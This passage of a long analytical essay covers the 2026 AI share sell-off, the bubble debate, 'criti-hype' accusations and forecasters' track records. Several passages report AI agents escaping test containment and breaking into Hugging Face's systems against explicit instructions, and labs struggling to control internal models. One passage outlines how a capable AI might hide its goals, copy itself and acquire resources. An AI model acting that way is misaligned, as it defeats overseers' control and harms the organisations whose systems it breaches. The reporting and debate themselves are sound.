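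That comparison is too harsh in some ways. Google and Meta use many of their chips for their own search results and advertisements, other companies also sell AI, and part of the $650 billion goes on buildings and power connections that last for decades. But the comparison also leaves out the $410 billion that the same companies had already spent in 2025. By any reasonable calculation, revenue has to keep growing very fast for several years.

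### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

*Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares lost 47.5 percent of their value between 6 October and 20 November 2026. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell 17.9 percent, and the broader S&P 500 fell 11.6 percent. Nvidia is more exposed than most companies to doubts about data centres because it makes over 90 percent of sales of the GPUs that run language models, according to American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and what it would earn, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres.

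OpenAI had put off its share sale, probably until 2027. Barmann (2026) thought that decision was looking wiser by the day in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price touched $114.99 that day, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* that a private sale and extra shares brought the total raised to $119.5 billion.

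Investors had hoped that Anthropic's listing would revive the whole AI sector, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026). On 24 November the shares fell as low as $76, below the IPO price of $83 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*, 2026). The investment bank Canaccord had just set a price target of $135 (Moadel, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, 2026). CoreWeave, a former Ethereum miner, fell 8 percent the same morning.

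Anthropic's price was high relative to its sales and profits. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026) put it at roughly 40 times annual sales. If those sales never grew and Anthropic kept 15 percent of them as profit, its adjusted margin in the third quarter, it would take about 267 years to earn what buyers were paying. Nearly all of the price therefore depended on expected growth. This gives the shares a good deal of speculative value, even though many people find Claude useful.

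The sell-off was severe for Nvidia and fairly mild for the market as a whole. On 4 December, after another bad day, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua. That was roughly an eighth below its October record, which could be the start of a crash or an ordinary correction.

### The case that AI is a bubble

Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, argued in October 2026 that AI companies had made success almost impossible for themselves. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (McNamee, 2026), he grants that chatbots are "often helpful" and that AI may one day transform the economy. But he thinks the industry has already spent too much to recover the money "irrespective of the quality of any company's products". This argument is stronger than Doctorow's first one because it would hold even if the products were excellent.

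In July McNamee had estimated the spending at $1.4 trillion, according to Investment Watch Blog's *Early $GOOGL & $META investor Roger McNamee* (2026). He added that the big companies were using the same technology to compete for the same one or two winning positions, so most would lose. Price cuts support his argument. Anthropic gave up about $600 million between the second and third quarters through cheaper models and discounts. If several companies can sell nearly the same answer, competition pushes the price towards the cost of producing it, which leaves nothing to pay for the chips.

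Scherer, a fellow at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, is more concerned with who would get hurt. The eight most valuable American companies, all of which have invested heavily in AI, make up nearly 40 percent of the S&P 500, and more Americans own shares than ever. The companies are also borrowing more, often from lightly regulated private lenders. Consistent with this, Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that five of the biggest builders, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their businesses brought in.

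Many of the loans for data centres fall due within a few years, so Scherer argues that a crash could come even if AI does transform the economy, provided it does so more slowly than lenders expect. Borrowers who miss a payment may lose their data centres before the customers arrive, while owners without debt can wait.

Some of the money also circulates between AI companies and their suppliers. A chip maker may invest in an AI company, which then spends the money on chips. The chip maker can report higher sales and the AI company can report new investment, though no outside customer has paid for anything. Prof G Media says that such deals were common late in the dot-com boom, and that one company's failure can bring down the next in the chain. The deals do little harm as long as outside customers keep spending more.

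Some central bankers have been worried too. At the European Central Bank's annual meeting in July 2026, Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said the internet had turned out better than anyone imagined, "but we still got the dotcom bubble". *What Went on at This Meeting of Powerful Central Bankers* (Pearl, 2026) collects this and other remarks from a Reuters report. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, thought AI would affect financial stability whether it delivered too much or too little. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, was far more optimistic and compared the boom to the first or second inning of a baseball game.

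### How well the case holds up

McNamee's essay also contains weaker claims. He challenged AI's supporters to explain why there seemed to be no business customers who pay more than it costs to serve them. But Anthropic's accounts, published in the following days, show that the company sells mostly to businesses and made an operating profit in the second quarter. He also described its share sale as a chance for existing investors to cash out. They can sell more easily now, but the $81.3 billion raised went to Anthropic itself. People who bought at $83 were losing money on 24 November, as he would have expected, though four days of trading prove little.

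Scherer relies partly on METR's first trial of programmers, but METR's later trial suggested the opposite. He also repeats Zitron's claim that all the leading developers lose billions of dollars a year, which was no longer true of Anthropic's operations by mid-2026. Neither problem affects his argument about debt.

Piper replies that the situation has changed since 2024, when critics pointed out that few companies used AI, that it was expensive to run and that it might not improve. AI has since improved, the same ability costs much less, and about 30 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have contracts with a leading AI start-up. She insists that the case for a bubble has to be about revenue, because awkward interviews and silly mistakes don't show that a company will run out of money.

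But The Argument concedes that programming alone probably cannot justify all the planned data centres unless AI keeps improving. The United States had 1.9 million software engineers, testers and similar workers in 2024, and their salaries come to about $250 billion a year. The illustrative sum above suggests that even if AI companies collected all of that money, it would not quite pay for the equipment of 2026 over five years. Piper also thinks that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could bankrupt one or both of them but benefit their customers. She notes that delays in building data centres, which critics treat as another sign of failure, would reduce the oversupply that the same critics predict.

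The evidence both for and against a bubble has grown, roughly as Thompson (2026) observed in March in *‘Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.’* Spending has risen beyond what looked reckless a year earlier, but revenue has risen too. At the end of 2026, it seems that some investors will lose a great deal, because the companies cannot all win the same customers. Whether those losses will amount to the collapse of a bubble depends on revenue in 2027 and 2028, which nobody knows.

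### Railways, the dot-com crash and what a bubble leaves behind

AI could be an important technology even if it is also a bubble, though many people assume otherwise. Britain's railways were both. In the 1840s British investors rushed to buy railway shares, and Parliament approved thousands of miles of new line. By 1850 the shares had lost more than half their value. Companies never built about a third of the approved lines, but trains ran on the rest, and some of those lines are still in use. Railways changed Britain, as investors had expected, but the investors received less of the benefit than they had hoped.

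The dot-com crash followed a similar course. The Nasdaq fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002 and took about 15 years to regain its peak. As Piper puts it, the internet became even bigger than people had imagined, but Pets.com "didn't survive to see it". Metacast's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), a podcast summary, reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky considers AI spending one of the largest investment bubbles in history, like those in railways and optical fibre, but still expects AI to be transformative.

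In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (December 2023), Doctorow divided bubbles into those that leave something useful behind and those that do not. The dot-com crash left cheap servers, cheap offices and a generation of people who had learned to build websites, and WorldCom's fraud left optical fibre. Cryptocurrency, by contrast, he wrote, left some programmers who knew the language Rust and "a lot of bad digital art and worse Austrian economics".

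He was unsure which kind AI would be, but leaned towards the second for large models. He argued that customers would pay little for uses where mistakes did not matter, such as pictures for a fantasy game. In uses where mistakes were serious, such as radiology, AI would add to the cost because somebody had to check every answer. He could not think of any use that was both tolerant of mistakes and worth a lot of money.

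Programming has turned out to be close to one. Mistakes in code can be serious, but a programmer can run the program and test it before anyone relies on it, and checking code often takes much less work than writing it. Doctorow did not foresee how much businesses would pay for AI that helps with programming. He also predicted that Uber would collapse once it ran out of gullible investors. Sevilla and colleagues use Uber to make the opposite point, since it made its first annual profit in 2023 after losing $32.5 billion over 14 years.

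He expected electricity to make even a bankrupt company's models too expensive to run. According to Pearl, he still thought in December 2025 that most of the large models would disappear when the boom ended. But Epoch AI's data centre figures suggest that running costs are a small share of the total. If the $38 billion of construction and equipment lasts five years, it costs $7.6 billion a year, and operation adds only $0.9 billion. Someone who bought the site very cheaply from its creditors could therefore run it for not much more than a tenth of the original annual cost.

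However, a buyer would have to use the chips at once, whereas railway embankments and fibre could sit unused for ten years and still be useful. Other things would last longer, such as the power connections, the engineers' skills and the published research. Anyone can keep a copy of a model that its developer has released for download, and Doctorow expected small models of this kind to survive. By his test, then, AI looks more like the dot-com boom than like cryptocurrency.

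### What a crash would reveal about AI's dangers

A crash in AI shares would be evidence about AI's abilities only if customers caused it. If thousands of businesses cancelled their contracts because the models did not do the work, anyone who expects AI to become very powerful soon should reconsider. But the shares could also collapse because lenders demanded repayment, or because a price war gave customers excellent models for almost nothing. A price war would make AI cheaper and more widely used, and any harmful uses would also become cheaper and more common.

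A model can also be dangerous without being profitable. OpenAI was losing money when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a criminal who has downloaded a model can still use it if the developer cannot repay its loans.

A crash could still change how soon the dangers arrive. The companies pay for their largest training runs with investors' money. With less of it, they would probably take longer to build more powerful systems, which would give governments and researchers more time to prepare. A crash might also tempt a struggling company to spend less on testing or to release a model too early. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be stronger.

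Share prices are a poor measure of what AI can do, as the autumn of 2026 has already shown. While Nvidia was losing almost half its value, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

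## Whether warnings of catastrophe are a form of advertising

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote publicly that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Ten weeks later investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares. Hype critics think the two events are connected, because saying that a machine could end the world makes it sound worth owning. AI risk advocates think that Hubinger meant what he wrote and that investors bought the shares despite his warning.

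### Lee Vinsel's word and its later uses

Lee Vinsel, who teaches at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a phrase Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel listed AI, blockchain and cryptocurrencies among the technologies whose promoters were promising enormous social change. He complained that many critics believed these promises and disagreed only about whether people would like the change.

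The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* takes an example from Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is amazingly good at getting people to buy things. A critic who warns that Meta has built a "mind-control ray" accepts this claim and spreads it for free.

Vinsel was writing about academics and journalists. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a second essay, from 2024, in which he complained that they prefer to study fashionable inventions that few people use yet and neglect whatever is doing harm now. That complaint fits chatbots less well now that hundreds of millions of people use them.

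Other writers have since applied the term "criti-hype" to people inside the companies. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Vinsel had used it for critics who believed the industry's sales claims. LeCun (2023), who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, also used it against the industry's critics. In a post, he called Vinsel's essay "excellent" and explained criti-hype as work that magnifies a technology's "imagined dangers".

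On any of these definitions, a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates what the technology can do. Someone who warned in 2005 that mobile phones would reveal everybody's movements was repeating a correct sales claim. People who call a warning criti-hype are assuming that it exaggerates, and they still have to examine the technology to show that it does.

### The open letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* was one of many hostile responses. It pointed out that Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, two of the most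 vocal people on AI catastrophe, had also made grand promises to investors, and that such warnings kept their names in the press. It conceded that both men might believe what they were saying, and that AI had more substance than NFTs.

The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in support. Bender and her co-authors publicly accused the signatories of spreading fear and hype about imaginary minds while companies were already doing harm with existing products.

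The Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text that May. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* quotes its opening, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The rest of the sentence compared this risk to pandemics and nuclear war. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender replied by listing harms that had already happened, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their workers. Their book *The AI Con* describes who gains from such hype. Their case against the extinction risk depends largely on the parrot argument, so it weakens if language models can do much more than string words together.

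Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the three leading laboratories, all signed the sentence about extinction. None of them signed the pause letter, which asked them to stop work. Musk did sign it, but he had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks earlier. This is what one would expect if powerful people were using the warnings for their own purposes. But Gary Marcus also signed the pause letter, and he is very unlikely to have been advertising language models.

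The accusation of advertising can mean three things:

- The people who warn do not believe what they say.
- They believe it, but their warnings help to sell AI.
- Whatever they believe, their warnings draw attention away from the harm that AI is doing now.

### Events from August to November 2026

By the end of August 2026, it was public knowledge that OpenAI's agents had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Phillips says that Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their models had also escaped containment during tests and reached outside networks. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human thinking in general.

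On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He wrote that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt", evidently because he expected the usual response.

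Hubinger answered that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his figure of more than 10 percent, which was a personal judgement rather than a calculation. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon's post soon passed 150 million views. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that employees in more senior positions were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, also saw a meaningful risk. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

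The bill that Sanders and Casar presented on 23 September would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Developers would have to pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the ban would cover "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify the system's own functions. On a strict reading, that might include systems that companies already have.

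The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. That week Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also wanted to drop the word "artificial" from the name because it "makes it sound fake".

In late November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

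### How four writers read these events

| Writer | Do the people who warn believe it? | Who gains from the warnings? | Is AI seriously dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamee | He thinks the industry used the warnings deliberately | AI companies, which look unstoppable and avoid blame | Yes, to consumers and the economy, but it will not kill everyone |
| Jones | He calls the warnings self-promotion | AI companies, which get free publicity and perhaps convenient laws | Yes, through biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure |
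| Seymour | Coxon and Hubinger do | AI companies, which attract investment | Yes, through the damage it is doing already |
| Phillips | Many do, and have nothing to sell | Sometimes the industry | Yes, even if extinction is unlikely |

McNamee thinks the industry talked about existential risk so that AI would seem inevitable and nobody would hold its makers responsible. He accepts that the break-in at Hugging Face happened, and he regards it and another at Australian government agencies as negligence and possibly a crime. He concludes that the companies should be held legally accountable, which few AI risk advocates would dispute.

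Jones, whose article first appeared on the website of the campaign group Pull the Plug, complains that Coxon offered no evidence and almost no explanation of how extinction would happen. But he accepts at the end that AI might help to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and calls the existential threat "very real, even if not dystopian or apocalyptic". He objects mostly to the exaggeration, which he thinks makes it harder for people to take the real risks seriously.

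Seymour gives the account that Jones found missing, but only to reject it. The argument, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, is that an AI system can become very capable without acquiring good goals, and that training may give it a goal nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off, so a capable system would have a reason to hide its goal, copy itself to other computers and acquire resources, and people might then be in its way.

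Seymour objects that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He argues that researchers who speak of its goals are only describing regularities in its output, and that it's a mistake to treat these as causes that could produce new goals. But he concedes that researchers predict its behaviour well, in a range of tests, by treating it as if it had goals. Most of the safety argument needs only that concession. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems against explicit instructions, and the damage would have been the same whether or not they wanted anything. Seymour's objection is stronger against the longer argument that a model would come to plan humanity's removal, since a regularity that holds in tests may not extend that far.

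Phillips compares the warnings to those of the boy who cried wolf. Earlier scares, such as the fear that a particle accelerator near Geneva would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, came to nothing. But in the story a wolf does come, and nobody listens. Phillips thinks criti-hype is plausible in some cases but no substitute for looking at the evidence. The American left divided over this. Futrelle sided with Phillips in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (*The Nation*, 2026). In Britain, Ball described extinction as a story imposed by the AI industry in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

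### Who warns, and what it costs them

If the warnings were insincere, they should come mostly from people who profit from AI, and should stop when those people have nothing left to sell. Coxon doesn't fit this pattern well. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after about four months, two months before he would have owned the shares that were part of his pay, and that he was leaving the industry. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a very high price. He did gain fame, and some people would value 150 million views more than a lot of money. But an employee who only wanted to push up Anthropic's value would have stayed two more months to get his shares.

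Others who warn about AI have little or no stake in AI companies. Phillips mentions Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about the risk to banks' systems, and the British government's AI Security Institute, which has shifted its evaluations from ethical concerns to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. But they warn of much narrower dangers than extinction, and an institute that tests AI for dangers gets more money if people believe the dangers are real. Yudkowsky does warn of extinction, and he began long before there was an AI product to promote.

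Many of the people who gain most from AI sales play down the danger. They include Andreessen and Sacks, who have invested in AI, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has sold more equipment to the AI industry than anyone else. If predictions of extinction were good for business, we would expect Huang to make them.

The warnings hardest to dismiss as insincere come from AI company employees who supported the Sanders bill. They publicly asked Congress to outlaw what their employers are trying to build and to send some offenders to prison. According to Fortune, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and he did not think anyone should take that gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the "most likely outcome" of the present course was "an existential catastrophe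 for humanity".

Sincere people can still be wrong, and these people's views aren't independent of one another. Someone who thinks AI will change everything is more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic than someone who thinks it is autocomplete. Marks observes that senior employees worry more, which may be because they know more or because the founders and their early colleagues came from circles that already feared AI. The Axios report is somewhat better evidence, since it describes a change of mind after employees had tested particular models, but outsiders cannot examine those models.

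### Do the warnings sell AI?

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be honest and still work as advertising. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, says that companies worth trillions of dollars need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could cause extinction. If it can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He counts Coxon and Amodei as part of the sales effort, "intentional or not".

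His own research suggests otherwise, at least for ordinary customers. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found that they were about efficiency and helping entrepreneurs. Companies choose every word of these commercials, which show AI organising a book club or helping with a eulogy. *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes executives who hope that more cheerful messages will reduce the public's hostility. If these executives believed that fear was good for sales, they would not be trying to get rid of it.

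A technology's danger is also a poor indicator of its usefulness. Anthrax could kill many people, but that doesn't make it useful. A business that wants software to handle its accounts needs the software to follow instructions, so it has a reason not to buy an agent that breaks into another company's computers against orders.

The suspicion that warnings are advertising has more support when the audience is investors. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full version as too dangerous to release. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July, and in November OpenAI released the full model after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 made basic mistakes, such as adding one trophy to two and getting five. OpenAI's researchers may have been honestly cautious, but journalists and investors learned from the episode that calling a model "too dangerous to release"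 can make it sound impressive. The employees' fears about unreleased models in 2026 could have the same effect, although a company earns nothing from a model it cannot sell.

Fear also helped to create the industry. Seymour cites Musk's early claim, taken from *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, that AI could kill everyone but climate change would not. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they did not trust DeepMind, which Google had recently bought, to develop AI safely. Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. In each case, the founders argued that a dangerous technology was coming anyway and that careful people should build it first. Seymour sums up this reasoning as "the risk is the justification". This account does not require anyone to have lied. Sincere fear attracted donors and talented staff to companies that then built the technology those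 people feared, and this is the best evidence that the warnings have served the industry.

Two academic papers try to explain how this can happen without deceit. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "deep hype" for promises so far-reaching and distant that nobody can check them now. Deep hype can keep money coming for years, whereas ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. He adds that investors who say they are protecting humanity's future can present an enormous gamble as a moral duty. The paper is theoretical, and an accurate long-range warning would look much like deep hype at first, although Coxon and Hubinger did give time limits.

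In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that a word such as "hallucination" suggests a mind, but a researcher who is challenged can retreat to a narrow technical meaning. They call this "glosslighting", and stress that a speaker can benefit from it without intending to deceive anyone. "Agent" is another of their examples, and the news that agents had "escaped" certainly sounded more dramatic than a report of software that broke through poor security. Luccioni works at Hugging Face. The break-in was real, however, regardless of the wording.

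Anthropic's flotation was too messy to be a good test of what investors think of warnings of catastrophe. *Chamath Palihapitiya* (Duprey, 2026) reported that Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, thought the talk of extinction could sink a $2.3 trillion share sale. American companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks, and employees were warning of extinction. The sale went ahead, so he was too pessimistic. The offer price implied a value of roughly $1.5 trillion, well below the earlier figure. But Nvidia had lost almost half its value in the meantime, and nobody can separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of the sell-off.

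The fact that AI companies issue warnings while raising money is also weak evidence that the warnings are advertising. The leading companies have been raising money almost continuously since 2023, so practically any warning would coincide with a funding round.

### What the companies lobby for

A company's lobbying is usually a better guide to what it wants than its speeches. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license powerful AI systems. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. Greg Brockman later helped finance Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation. There is good reason to suspect that OpenAI warns about danger in general while resisting particular rules.

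Anthropic has paid for the opposite campaign. Jones suspects "regulatory capture", in which a large company supports rules because they will cost its smaller rivals more. That happens in other industries, but the California AI safety law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but not its small rivals. The company may still gain in other ways, such as by seeming more trustworthy to business customers.

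The response to the Sanders bill is harder to interpret. Some industry leaders were urging Congress to act, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives were appealing to the United Nations on the day the bill came out. Casar said that some people in the industry opposed a compulsory American pause unless other countries agreed to one. A company might well ask for a treaty that would take years to negotiate either because it was only pretending to be afraid or because it truly feared losing to a less careful competitor in China. Casar preferred to judge the companies by a simpler standard, that no other industry gets to set its own limits according to how much risk it feels like taking.

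### Do the warnings hide present harms?

The version of the accusation that matters most to Bender and Hanna is that warnings of catastrophe take attention away from present harms. A senator who spends a morning on superintelligence, for example, cannot spend it on wrongful arrests. Warnings can have this effect even if they are all sincere. Experiments have tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms, and the events of 2026 also offer some political evidence.

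Sanders, who took up the warnings more than any other politician, had proposed in June to tax the shares of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds in a public fund. In November, two months after Coxon's post, voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot. Neither fact suggests that talk of extinction had distracted people from money, electricity or their neighbourhoods. The pause letter also mentioned disinformation and lost jobs. But there is no campaign of comparable size against wrongful arrests and biased software, so attention to AI in general may not have helped the people Bender and Hanna had in mind.

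Exaggeration can also do harm more directly. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, argues that people who overstated AI's abilities encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it was ready. But an army that buys an unreliable system has probably listened to a salesman's promises. Someone who took Coxon seriously would be more reluctant to connect AI to weapons.

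Some writers on the left think the argument about hype misses the point. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that the bitter quarrel over extinction and existing harms hides a more important divide between people who want to make AI more profitable and people who want to make it more humane. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he accepts that AI poses existential risks and concludes that dealing with them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. Hagen Blix argues in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that ending the hype would solve hardly any problems, because they come from what companies and governments want to use AI for. An employer can use a modest program to underpay people even if the program is described accurately.

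### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Boosters also think money is behind the warnings, but they accuse different people. In November 2025 Sacks, still in his White House post, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) explains that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors connected with effective altruism, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. The largest funder by far was Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement was top-down.

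The donors and their money are real, and they have probably made the warnings more prominent. But Sacks's evidence that the money had changed public opinion was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The poll doesn't establish that the money caused this gap, because the two countries differ in far more than how much effective altruists spend there.

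Open Philanthropy answered that it expects great benefits from AI, and that leaders of both American parties share its concern about the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the donors have paid to spread. If he is right, the campaign has had little effect on what most people worry about.

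Sacks thinks the warnings have turned Americans against AI, while Seymour thinks they help the companies attract investment. Both could be partly right, because voters and investors can react differently to the same prediction. But the companies also need customers and permission to build data centres, so frightening the public is a risky way to attract investors.

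## How the predictions of both sides have turned out

Someone who cannot judge a forecast about AI can still check how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. The columnist Ed Zitron expected the AI bubble to burst by the middle of 2026. Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code by September 2025. Neither forecast came true on time.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the probability a person stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

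Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Suppose one person gives a 90 percent chance of a crash within a year, and another gives 30 percent. If no crash comes, the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.09. If a crash comes, they score 0.01 and 0.49. Anyone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

Under this rule, exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. If she privately thinks a crash is 70 percent likely and says so, she can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100 percent to sound decisive, she can expect a worse score of 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

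Commentators seldom state a probability, a date and an event that everybody would recognise if it happened, and nobody can score a prediction without all three. Scores also depend on the choice of questions, so they are comparable only between people who answered the same ones. For example, a person who makes one completely confident mistake and 99 safe predictions that the sun will rise scores 0.01, which looks excellent.

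### Ed Zitron's misses

Zitron has a background in public relations and now earns his living mainly from a podcast and a newsletter with nearly 115,000 subscribers. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), and *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes some of the results.

| What Zitron said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta was "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Its revenue grew 22 percent in 2025 |
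| Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job | Gemini reached 750 million |
| Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could not plausibly sell for even $10 billion | It sold for $60 billion in 2026 |
| The AI bubble would burst "No later than Q2 2026" | AI shares fell sharply in the fourth quarter, and nobody yet knows whether that was the start of a crash |

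Zitron attached no probabilities to these claims. Luu reads the most scornful ones as at least 99.9999 percent confident, so each miss would score almost exactly 1. That is a harsh reading of rude remarks about an executive, but even if Zitron meant only 80 percent, each miss would score 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by always saying 50 percent.

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without specifying right or wrong ones, read or skimmed the articles it linked to, and dropped the predictions that were too vague to check. He also left out Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, because he thought it too close to a certainty to earn any credit. OpenAI did raise the money, but a Reddit user had counted the prediction as a failure, thinking Zitron had predicted that the company would collapse within two years.

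This method is reasonable but loose, and Luu, who plainly finds Zitron's work exasperating, says the review almost certainly contains errors. Several of the misses also follow from Zitron's belief in 2024 that language models had nearly stopped improving, so they are partly one big mistake counted several times.

### From weak demand to alleged fraud

In The Argument in April 2026, Piper focused on how Zitron's reasons had changed. She compared an article he had published that month with one from March 2024. In the earlier one, he quoted companies that had told investors AI was adding nothing to their revenue, and he asked whether there was any reason to expect the models to get much better. Piper thinks this was a good argument until the models improved and businesses began to pay for them.

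By 2026 Zitron was questioning whether the revenue was real. He compared OpenAI to FTX and wrote that he had no proof but would bet that OpenAI counted free usage as sales. He also asked how Anthropic's monthly revenue could have risen from $700 million in December 2025 to at least $2.3 billion in April 2026. Piper took these doubts as an admission that he could no longer make the economic case.

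A person can change arguments and still be right about fraud, so the accounts are a better test. Anthropic has since filed accounts in which a false figure could lead to prosecution, and they show even higher average monthly revenue for the quarter that began that April. Zitron had earlier tried to show that Anthropic's figures did not add up. According to Luu, the journalist Timothy B. Lee found that Zitron's spreadsheet left out some days, counted ten days in March twice and treated two months as one. Once those errors were fixed, the figures added up.

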